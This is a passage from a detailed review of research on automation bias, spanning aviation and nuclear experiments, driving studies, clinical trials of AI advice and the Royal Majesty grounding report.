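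In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Participants seem to have judged the reliability of the alarm and the diagnosis separately. If so, an instructor would have to demonstrate a failure of each.

Experiencing one real failure seems to reduce errors about as well as training does. By the second missed alarm, the untrained group's error rate had fallen from 80% to 22%, close to the trained group's 18%. This is little help in work where the first failure can be fatal.

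### Accountability and the cost of looking

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried a different remedy in an experiment published in 2000, making some of their 181 participants accountable for their work. They measured checking directly, whereas Skitka had earlier counted errors. Participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors.

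The responsibility account predicts this result, but people who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit would behave the same way, because accountability makes the consequences of an error worse for them. The experiment shows that users can check more when they have a reason to, but not why they check too little without one.

The experiment also bears on the idea that people defer to machines as experts. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, participants who believed that computers make better decisions made somewhat more commission errors, but Skitka's group considered the relationship fairly weak. In their earlier work, where the evidence was in plain view, such beliefs had strongly predicted whether people followed a computer against it. In the later experiment, people had to make an effort to obtain the evidence.

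Skitka's group conclude that vigilance and effort matter more when information is hard to reach. The causes of commission errors may therefore depend partly on the display. Many users never open raw data that they must click to see, but if the data are already visible, a wrong choice is more likely to reflect the user's belief that the computer is more reliable than they are.

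## Pooled results and simulations of real workplaces

An experiment with nine to 15 people in a group is often too small to distinguish a moderate difference between two aids from chance. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, can sometimes detect such a difference. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published one on what happens as machines take over more of a task. They tested whether more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees have farther to fall.

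### Combining 18 experiments

The researchers searched for experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. They ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving 0 to working by hand, 1 to the least automated aid, and so on. An aid ranked higher if it covered a later stage of the task, did more of the work within a stage, or both. This rule can't rank a powerful information display against a weak recommendation, because the display does more of the work within its stage but the recommendation covers a later stage. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

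The researchers also ranked the conditions. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so they gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. For example, if one of three aids produced better performance and the other two did not differ, the best aid got rank 3 and the others each got rank 1.5.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). It compares the conditions in pairs. If *C* pairs have the same order in both rankings, *D* pairs have opposite orders and *T* pairs are tied on the result, then:

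tau = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*C* + *D*) × (*C* + *D* + *T*)]

Onnasch and her colleagues calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the values:

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | <0.001 |
| Main task by hand, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
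| Workload reported by users | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit for the main task is the clearest result. The results behind the other averages often conflict. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss with more automation, four found no relation and two found a gain. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, because a drop of 5 percentage points and a drop of 50 count the same if both are significant. Small experiments produce more ties, which may have hidden some real effects.

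The second row covers people who had to work by hand after the automation stopped completely, like a driver whose navigation unit goes blank. The driver who follows an instruction into Mill Street has a unit that still works but gives wrong directions. The researchers grouped omission and commission errors with questionnaires and other measures under situation awareness. The −0.34 therefore doesn't estimate how much more often people follow wrong advice as automation increases.

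### The boundary between analysis and action

The best-known finding of the meta-analysis is that negative effects are most likely when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. Six of the 18 experiments compared aids that analyse information with aids that select actions. For the main task in these six, tau was +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 across all 18.

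Onnasch and her colleagues attribute the result to the "generation effect", the finding that people better remember things they have produced themselves. Someone who chooses each action stays familiar with the situation and can take over more easily. Where a difficult takeover would be a serious concern, the researchers advise designers to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

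The −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no value for performance after a breakdown. The two values, −0.82 and −1, average −0.91. Both came from one research group (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch), two of whose members also worked on the meta-analysis.

Tau also can't show where the drop occurred. Suppose an experiment compares a diagnosis, a recommendation and an automatic repair. If people do equally well after losing either of the first two aids and worse after losing the third, two pairs have opposite orders and one is tied, so tau is −0.82. Tau is also −0.82 if people do worse after losing either the second or the third aid, even though the drop then comes at the recommendation rather than at the repair, where the machine begins to act.

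The six included Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment and the battlefield experiment by Rovira and her colleagues. Both found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, at least under some conditions. Those findings did not contribute to the −0.90, because a wrong display is not a breakdown. In the table of pooled results, the two experiments contribute only to the evidence on working automation and workload.

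The situation awareness results show no sign of a sharp change at the boundary. Three of the six experiments measured it, with values of 0, 0 and −0.71. Their average, about −0.24, is slightly weaker than the average for all 11 experiments.

The researchers looked for the boundary after they had the main results, and they also checked whether expertise, the number of tasks or the type of display made a difference. The more such comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis with some separate support from the individual experiments on wrong recommendations, but the meta-analysis does not establish it for omission and commission errors.

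### A simulated robotic arm in space

Li and colleagues used a more specialised task in *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (2014). Thirty-six participants acted as payload specialists, steering a robotic arm to a target. One aid recommended camera views and another helped control the arm's path. The researchers varied the stage of automation for each aid. In some scenarios, either the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed.

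Later stages of automation progressively improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but led to severe losses when it failed. Li and colleagues warn that operators may not notice a failure or may struggle to recover from it. They prefer a medium stage of automation. The meta-analysis gives less support to that advice, since it found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without drawbacks.

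This experiment was apparently one of the 18 in the meta-analysis, listed there as a manuscript in preparation, so it does not independently support the meta-analysis. Li also worked on both. Automating the arm's path involves carrying out an action, so the losses did not necessarily come from recommendations.

### Whether the trade-off appears in real work

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the 18 experiments tested students on laboratory tasks. Only four used other participants. Two of these tested military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other in futuristic scenarios that only partly matched their experience. The remaining two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

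Jamieson and Skraaning see little evidence of the predicted effects across these four studies. Tau for the main task with working automation was −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, and all three values for situation awareness were 0. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that removing the four studies would make the model better at predicting what students do after a few hours of training. They also criticise the meta-analysis for lacking a warning about extending its findings to complex workplaces.

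Four experiments are also too few to show that the trade-off is absent. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown. The +1 comes from the icing experiment, and the table leaves out the harm from that experiment's wrong displays.

The dispute began with an article by Kaber on whether levels of automation are a useful guide for designers. The article opened a journal's special issue on whether research methods were keeping up with automated vehicles and other new systems, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results. He still finds the levels handy, wants researchers to develop more detailed versions, and is reluctant to discard them without a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages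 & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that some of Kaber's concerns could be met by simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help if the basic concept is wrong. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had defined levels of automation for their pilots. Several dropped the levels after trying them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations that don't form a single scale. Although a meta-analysis can rank the few aids in an experiment, ranking the combinations used on a real flight deck may be impossible.

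#### Nuclear operators and computerised procedures

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list seven experiments on automation in realistic simulators between 1997 and 2004, including two on automated procedures. They then tested the trade-off directly with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, which reproduces the whole control room. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that situation awareness improved as automation increased. They did not find the predicted reduction in workload or loss of performance after a failure.

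Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the set-up in more detail in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply published the same year. A computerised procedure system guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. The study compared work by hand with three degrees of automation, using eight crews in each condition. In the failure scenarios, a valve in the plant did not close.

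Wickens and colleagues have five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps crews manage faults might well improve their performance in this situation, and the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
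- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying "in the loop" as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance after a failure.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off.

The first objection is the most important for automation bias. In a fair test, the procedure system would have recommended a wrong step or failed to report a dangerous state, and the researchers would have counted how many crews noticed. Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because in real accidents the automation often does what its designers intended but with bad data from a faulty sensor. That is a good reason to study more kinds of failure, but a test with a stuck valve and a working aid still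 doesn't show how crews respond to wrong advice.

The objection about sample size is also serious, because with eight crews each working under two conditions, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least nearly 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. The improvement in situation awareness was large enough to detect. In what appears to be an early analysis of the same experiment, the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variance in that measure, after excluding variance due to other factors. Since the measure concerned general knowledge of which readings matter, the crews may have learned more about the procedure from the more automated versions without becoming more aware of the plant's current state.

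The operators' own reports deserve some weight, because licensed operators know what it is like to lose track of a plant. But people are unreliable at reporting what they checked, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that weren't there. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether the trade-off applies to complex workplaces.

### Glances off the road in partially automated cars

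Researchers have far more data on where people look while driving. A partially automated car controls both steering and speed under certain conditions, but the driver has to supervise it and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies comparing partially automated and manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total.

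Seventeen samples had data on where drivers looked, six of them from real roads and 11 from simulators. With the automation on, drivers looked less at areas relevant to driving and more at other things. The average change was about half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect:

| Change with partial automation | Size in standard deviations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
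| All measures combined | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| More looking at the instrument panel | 0.66 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| More looking at other areas off the road | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Less looking at the road and mirrors | 0.62 | 0.16 to 1.08 |

The change did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and a test showed no sign of publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results). But results varied between studies more than chance would explain. In one simulator study, drivers with automation even spent more time looking at cues that helped them anticipate what other traffic would do.

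In these studies the car carries out the action itself, which is a later stage than decision automation, and the comparison is with no automation. A driver who follows spoken directions still has to look at the road to steer, so the results cannot be used to estimate how much less drivers look around with turn instructions than with a map. The results fit the finding from the life-support simulation that people checked less thoroughly when the computer carried out repairs, while there was no visible difference when it only recommended them.

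Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers get bored supervising the car and look around to keep themselves occupied. Spare mental capacity may not be the whole explanation, since the pooled studies found almost no overall difference in mental workload between driving with and without automation (0.04 standard deviations). Drivers did report less workload with automation when they also had a second task.

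As Moray and Inagaki's argument implies, looking away more often is complacent only if it exceeds what safe supervision allows, and a driver supervising automation needs less information about the lane than one steering by hand. One possible standard comes from the US road safety agency's guidelines, which count a task as distracting if single glances away last more than two seconds and total time with eyes off the road is more than 12 seconds. An average in standard deviations doesn't show how many drivers exceeded those limits.

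The evidence that drivers take up other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. Drivers did so slightly more with automation overall (0.28 standard deviations), but the increase came mainly from three simulator samples. On real roads the increase was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant, and this set of studies showed signs of publication bias. Vasta and Biondi cite a study by Dunn and colleagues that followed two groups of drivers for at least a year and suggested that drivers become more complacent and more likely to take up distracting activities as they get used to the automation.

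### The 70% estimate

People who use an unreliable aid may do worse than they would alone. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined earlier studies, mainly of alerting and diagnostic aids, to estimate the reliability below which this happens. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put the threshold at 70–75%. Designers often shorten this to a rule that an aid should be right at least 70% of the time.

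The break-even point depends on how much a correct output helps and how much a wrong one hurts. If a correct output improves users' accuracy by *G* percentage points over working alone, and a wrong output reduces it by *L*, the aid breaks even at a reliability of:

*r* = *L* / (*L* + *G*)

A threshold of 70% therefore means that a wrong output does about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 75%, it does three times as much. The formula gives quite different thresholds for three of the experiments that had a group or condition without an aid:

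| Experiment | Gain when the aid is right | Loss when it is wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icing displays, pilots | 12 points | 59 points | 83% |
| Monitoring aid, students | 13 points | 52 points | 80% |
| Battlefield choices | At most 11 points | 19 points | At least 63% |

The students' figure assumes equal numbers of silent failures and false directives. The battlefield figure is a minimum because participants were already right 89% of the time without an aid. People who do a task well alone have little to gain from help, so they need a more reliable aid.

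These thresholds span a wider range than 70–75%, so the estimate is a poor guide to any particular task. It also leaves out the time an aid saves and how serious its errors are.

Zhang and colleagues tested one aid on each side of the threshold. Thirty-six students sorted shapes as circle-like or ellipse-like, working alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. They responded more slowly with the 50% aid than alone, but neither significantly faster nor slower with the 82% aid.

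The slower responses fit the idea that a poor aid hinders users, but an aid that is right half the time in a two-way choice is no better than chance. The experiment couldn't show whether the threshold is nearer to 60%, 70% or 80%. The researchers excluded four participants who were right less than half the time when the 82% aid gave wrong advice about difficult shapes, because they took this as a sign that the four were not engaged in the task. Someone who relied heavily on the aid would make the same errors, so excluding these participants may have made the more reliable aid look safer than it was.

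In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. Reliability then affected performance less, and the correctness of each suggestion affected it more. Users can adjust to an aid's reliability only if they have a chance to learn it, and even then they may judge it badly. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which everyone used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Participants told the correct figure beforehand still underestimated it, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates.

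## Trials of AI advice and of advice shown with its evidence

Most of the aids in the older experiments followed a script or a set of written rules. AI systems that learn patterns from data are harder to check, because a user can't trace their output back to a rule. Researchers still use the older work to understand these systems. On automation bias, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review and the accountability experiment published in 2000, alongside newer studies of AI advice such as one on national security decisions.

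If the older findings carry over, people should make more errors with a faulty AI recommendation than with a faulty AI display. To prevent these errors, designers often propose showing the evidence beside the recommendation. This makes the recommendation easier to check, but users may still not check it.

### AI support in the trauma room

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) came close to repeating the older comparison, with medical staff as participants. They studied the treatment of badly injured children in the emergency department, where a team has to decide quickly whether a child needs a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

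Of 19 physicians asked what an AI system should tell them, 17 wanted recommended treatments and 15 wanted the patient information behind those recommendations, but only three wanted to know how well the model performed. It is strange that so few did, because users need some idea of how often an aid is wrong to judge how often to check it.

In the experiment, 35 doctors and other providers from six hospital systems each worked through 12 cases online. A recorded voice read the ambulance report and the examination findings, which took a minute and a half on average. Participants could answer any time until 30 seconds after the recording ended. Each person had three cases without AI, three with an information display, and six with the same display plus recommendations.

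The information display collected the findings and highlighted the abnormal ones as the voice announced them. In the recommendation cases, a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two treatments appeared once the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. Each participant was due to receive nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

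After excluding one participant who had technical problems, the researchers had 816 decisions to compare. An odds ratio above 1 means that correct decisions were more likely with the first arrangement than with the second:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
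| Information and recommendations against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Only the version with recommendations clearly beat working alone, but the two versions did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that recommendations are better than information. It also doesn't test the older contrast directly, because the researchers planted errors only in the recommendations and nobody saw a false information display. Still, adding advice that was wrong a quarter of the time did no visible harm to overall accuracy.

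#### When the advice was right and when it was wrong

Whether a recommendation was correct had no significant effect on participants' accuracy (p = 0.47). One reason is that in 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, participants answered and moved on before the advice appeared. In the other 274, 65% of final answers were right after correct advice (132 of 203) and 51% after wrong advice (36 of 71).

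Even participants who saw the advice had usually answered before seeing it. Correct advice led them to fix 15 of 66 earlier wrong answers, while wrong advice led them to abandon only two of 31 earlier right ones. In another 12 decisions, participants saw wrong advice before giving their first answer, and they followed it in half.

The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the inference Dzindolet's group drew from the camouflaged-soldier experiments that advice replaces thinking mainly when it comes first. Mastrianni and colleagues cite other studies in which people who had to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation accepted it less often, whether it was right or wrong. A navigation unit usually gives directions before the driver has chosen a street, so the trauma trial provides little evidence about advice of that kind.

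Some of the apparent benefit can't have come from the advice. The two AI displays were the same until the recording ended, yet among the final answers that participants had already chosen by then, 64% were right in the recommendation cases and 55% in the information cases. Part of the gap arises because the 64% excludes people who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the advice. The rest may come from chance or from differences between the cases each person saw.

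#### What the participants thought

Eighteen participants reported considering the recommendations and 12 reported ignoring them. An emergency physician found the AI's disagreement useful, even when the AI was wrong, because it forced a second look. A surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting". A surgical resident expected to be afraid of going against the AI in a real emergency, and others worried about the legal consequences of overriding it.

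Far fewer had concerns about the information display, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that users may examine such a display less critically than a recommendation. It can mislead by emphasising the wrong finding, and the version in the experiment did not show which findings the team had not yet collected. Replacing recommendations with information to prevent automation bias could therefore make users less suspicious of the aid.

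Some evidence points in the other direction. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people made decisions about nutrition. Participants who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people without AI, but those who received a recommendation after deciding did not. Learning is indirect evidence that people engaged with the material, although it doesn't show what they looked at.

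### Right answers that wrong advice overturned

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake alone. To account for this, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same 20 tissue images twice. The experts worked without AI the first time. At least two weeks later, they were given estimates from a working AI model that was accurate on about half of the images.

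The percentage matters because a genetic test can give a false result if the sample contains too little tumour. Rosbach's group took 25% as the minimum and counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They recorded automation bias only when an expert who had been right alone was wrong with incorrect advice from the AI.

This happened in 38 of 560 aided assessments, or about 7%. The researchers compare that rate with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues found in other medical fields.

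The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was wrong to begin with, so the chance that wrong advice will mislead an expert must be higher. As an illustration with invented proportions, suppose that the AI was on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of the assessments and that experts working alone had been right in 80% of those. Wrong advice would then have overturned 38 of 112 right answers, or about a third.

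Conversely, correct advice led experts to fix 29 wrong answers. So among the answers that moved to the AI's side of the threshold, more became wrong than became right. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. This can happen because an AI can bring most estimates closer to the truth while moving a few to the wrong side of the threshold. A hospital deciding whether to run the genetic test may care more about which side of the threshold an estimate falls on than about the average error.

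#### The missing second look

The experts never repeated the task without the AI. Pathologists differ widely in these estimates, and some experts would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second look even without the AI's advice. A comparison group that judged the images twice without help would show how many of the 38 reversals came from ordinary inconsistency.

The same gap affects the evidence on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has been given. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each aided estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. But a second unaided estimate would also have tended to resemble the AI's, since both are estimates for the same cells. Experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, although they moved less, and this is stronger evidence for anchoring.

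#### Ten seconds to decide

Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The attentional account predicts that people under such a load will rely on the aid more, and average reliance did rise, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure).

Wrong advice still overturned as many right answers with the countdown as without it (19 of 280 each). The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it. With only 19 errors in each condition, that difference has a standard error of about six points, so it could be chance.

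Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a user's confidence in an aided decision is poor evidence that they checked it.

The experts could check the AI's advice against the tissue image, the AI's markings of the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its reasoning. They still followed wrong advice in some cases. The evidence may have prevented other errors, but the experiment could not test this because no group saw the AI's number without the markings.

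### An AI that declines to answer

One way to keep wrong advice from misleading people is selective prediction, in which the system withholds any prediction it identifies as likely to do harm and asks the user to decide alone. Developers often evaluate this in simulations, which assume that a user who receives no prediction behaves like someone who has never had an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

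The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each cause has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For each cause, the AI gave a score from "unlikely" to "likely". A random half of the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced 28 of the 135 scores across the 45 patients. The researchers chose these 28 using the patients' known diagnoses, and about nine in ten of them were wrong. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong without the diagnoses, so the experiment shows close to the best that selective prediction can do.

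These are the results for the decisions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| Outcome | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given when needed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 55%, which was not significantly different from the 62% reached without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its unaided level. Missed treatment (false negatives) stayed above its unaided level, and was about as common after the message "the model defers to you" as after a prediction that was usually wrong.

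Everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the rise from 31%. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem because participants were randomly assigned to them.

#### How far this is an omission error

A clinician makes something close to an omission error when they would have treated a patient's pneumonia without AI advice, but leave it untreated when the AI gives no score for pneumonia. The readers who overlooked cancers that older mammography software had not marked made a similar mistake.

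But those readers had to interpret a missing mark, which could reasonably mean that the software had found nothing. The clinicians received an explicit message that the decision was theirs, and before continuing they had to tick a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They also read the whole case before any AI output appeared and had to answer separately for each cause, so they could not miss the question as a busy pilot can miss a gauge.

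The clinicians also did not seem complacent. On a four-point scale, they rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27) than when they worked alone (1.17). People who have stopped paying attention would be more likely to find the work easier. The error seems to lie in how the clinicians weighed the evidence, so a reminder to monitor the patient more closely might not correct it.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the statement they had ticked, or the diagnoses that the AI did score may have come to mind more easily, leading them to overlook the others. Either explanation should make clinicians less willing to treat a deferred condition whether or not the patient has it, so unnecessary treatment should have fallen below the unaided 40%. It was 41%, although the estimate is too imprecise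 to rule out a fall.

Familiarity with decision support tools may help. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, the false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI. Among those who had, it was two points higher. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

### Showing how the aid reached its advice

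Pathologists had to interpret an image, which can be hard even with the AI's markings beside it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which the task had a definite answer. The experiment followed the one by Gegoff and colleagues and used a similar recommender, which advised people on which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. The recommender was simulated, so the results concern the form of the advice and not AI as such.

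Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Rain and other conditions on the route could change each of these. A map showed all of this information, and participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The recommender was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had left out one of the conditions or miscalculated its effect.

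Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with little detail about the advice and 100 with much more. The detailed version showed which conditions the recommender had taken into account, how much it had added or subtracted for each, and which vehicle it rated better on each measure.

| Outcome | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
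| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

With the extra detail, the students' overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting good advice. The students became more inclined to agree with the recommender and caught no more of its mistakes than before, so their rate of commission errors did not change.

Gegoff's group had found much the same with an aid that was right on 90% of missions. Participants rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations when they could see the full calculation and 67% when they saw only its results. Averaged over both levels of reliability, they took 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision with the full calculation and 18 seconds with only the results. The group could not tell whether participants had ignored the display or had looked at it without understanding it, and recommends eye tracking or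 covered displays to find out.

The extra detail was the recommender's own account of its reasoning, not the raw data. If the recommender overlooked a storm, the detailed display showed no symbol for it, and only someone who compared the display with the map would notice. Someone who trusted the display could find it complete and convincing. Similarly, a navigation unit might add "Mill Street is open to traffic in both directions" to its instruction to turn. This gives the driver a specific claim to check against the no-entry sign, but it also gives a driver who isn't looking at the corner another reason to turn.

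#### Why a confidence label made no difference

In the same experiment, about half of the students also saw labels showing whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%, and the labels were accurate. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

The students did use the labels, rejecting 74% of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but 64% of those marked "highly confident". Students without labels rejected 73%. The "highly confident" label seems to have made students less likely to reject wrong advice, while the "somewhat confident" label made little difference.

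The labels also had little room to improve accuracy. The best strategy for using them was to follow every "highly confident" recommendation and work out the others alone. A student who did this, with the 82% accuracy that this group had shown in practice when working alone, would have been right on about 86% of missions. Students with the labels scored about 85%, and those without them about 84%.

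This may be why the result differs from that of the icing experiment, in which a confidence display reduced stalls. The pilots had to judge the ice largely by feel and had little time, so a warning that the advice might be wrong was more useful to them. But Tatasciore and colleagues point out that many of those pilots rejected low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

### What a test of language-model assistants would need

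None of these trials used a language model, which can provide both kinds of automation. It could tell a doctor whether a patient needs antibiotics (decision automation) or, if asked differently, summarise the evidence for and against, with links to the sources (information automation). Both answers can contain the same false statement.

The distinction between a summary and a verdict may be less clear in use. Writing a summary involves selecting and interpreting the evidence, as did producing the diagnosis in the life-support simulation. People in that simulation followed a wrong diagnosis about as often whether or not it came with recommended actions. If written summaries have the same effect, a doctor given a fluent summary may have little more reason to open the sources than a doctor given a verdict.

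In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) suggest studying an AI display as a collection of separate cues, each of which may affect a user's reasoning differently. Twenty-five physicians thought aloud while treating difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using displays that combined eight kinds of cue. Some cues helped the physicians resolve contradictions in a case, some made them consider alternatives, and others led them to prefer a particular plan. The study wasn't designed to count errors, so it can't show which cues make people check more.

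The study does show that a display can implicitly recommend an action. One of the cues was how often doctors had chosen a given plan for similar patients. Under the wording test, this cue counts as information because it states a fact rather than recommending an action. But a doctor who learns that most colleagues gave fluids has in effect received advice to give fluids. A language model's summary can contain many such statements, which an experimenter would have to remove to create a true information condition.

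A fair trial would give one group a verdict, another a summary, and a third both, with the same false claim planted in all three. A fourth group would work without the assistant. Checking would be easier to record than it was in the cockpit, because the computer can log which linked sources each person opens before deciding. But a person can open a paper and read only the title, so the researchers would also have to ask participants straight afterwards what they had read in the source about the disputed claim. The AutoCAMS experiment with 88 students also questioned participants straight afterwards.

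## What accident reports add

Experimenters can log every source that a participant opens, while accident investigators usually have to work out what people looked at from testimony and equipment records. But the people investigators study are professionals who had used an aid for months or years and had a great deal at stake. Two well-documented cases involve information automation and decision automation, respectively. The officers of a cruise ship relied on a display of their position, and American missile crews acted on a computer's classification of targets.

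### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

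The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, speed and compass heading. The estimate made no allowance for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, but the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm.

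The autopilot used the receiver's position to keep the ship on a programmed track. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The map on the radar screen therefore kept showing the ship on its track while wind and sea pushed it west-south-west.

#### Checks that shared the fault

The officers checked their position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, but they took it from the same GPS receiver. The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own estimate. Both positions now came from the same speed and compass data, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

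The officers might have seemed conscientious if judged only by how often they checked. The company required a position check at least every 30 minutes and the master wanted hourly plots, but neither rule required the officers to use an independent source.

The ship had a second positioning system, Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land. It showed the correct position after the grounding. The navigator expected the two systems to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the American coast. If the ship drifted steadily, the gap between them exceeded a mile after about two hours, so almost any comparison in the next 31 hours would have exposed the fault. The chief officer testified that he compared the systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to accept, because the ship was probably about 15 miles off course by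 then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

#### The last evening

At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he thought he didn't need to because the displays showed the ship on track. He had looked at raw data, but interpreted them using the faulty map.

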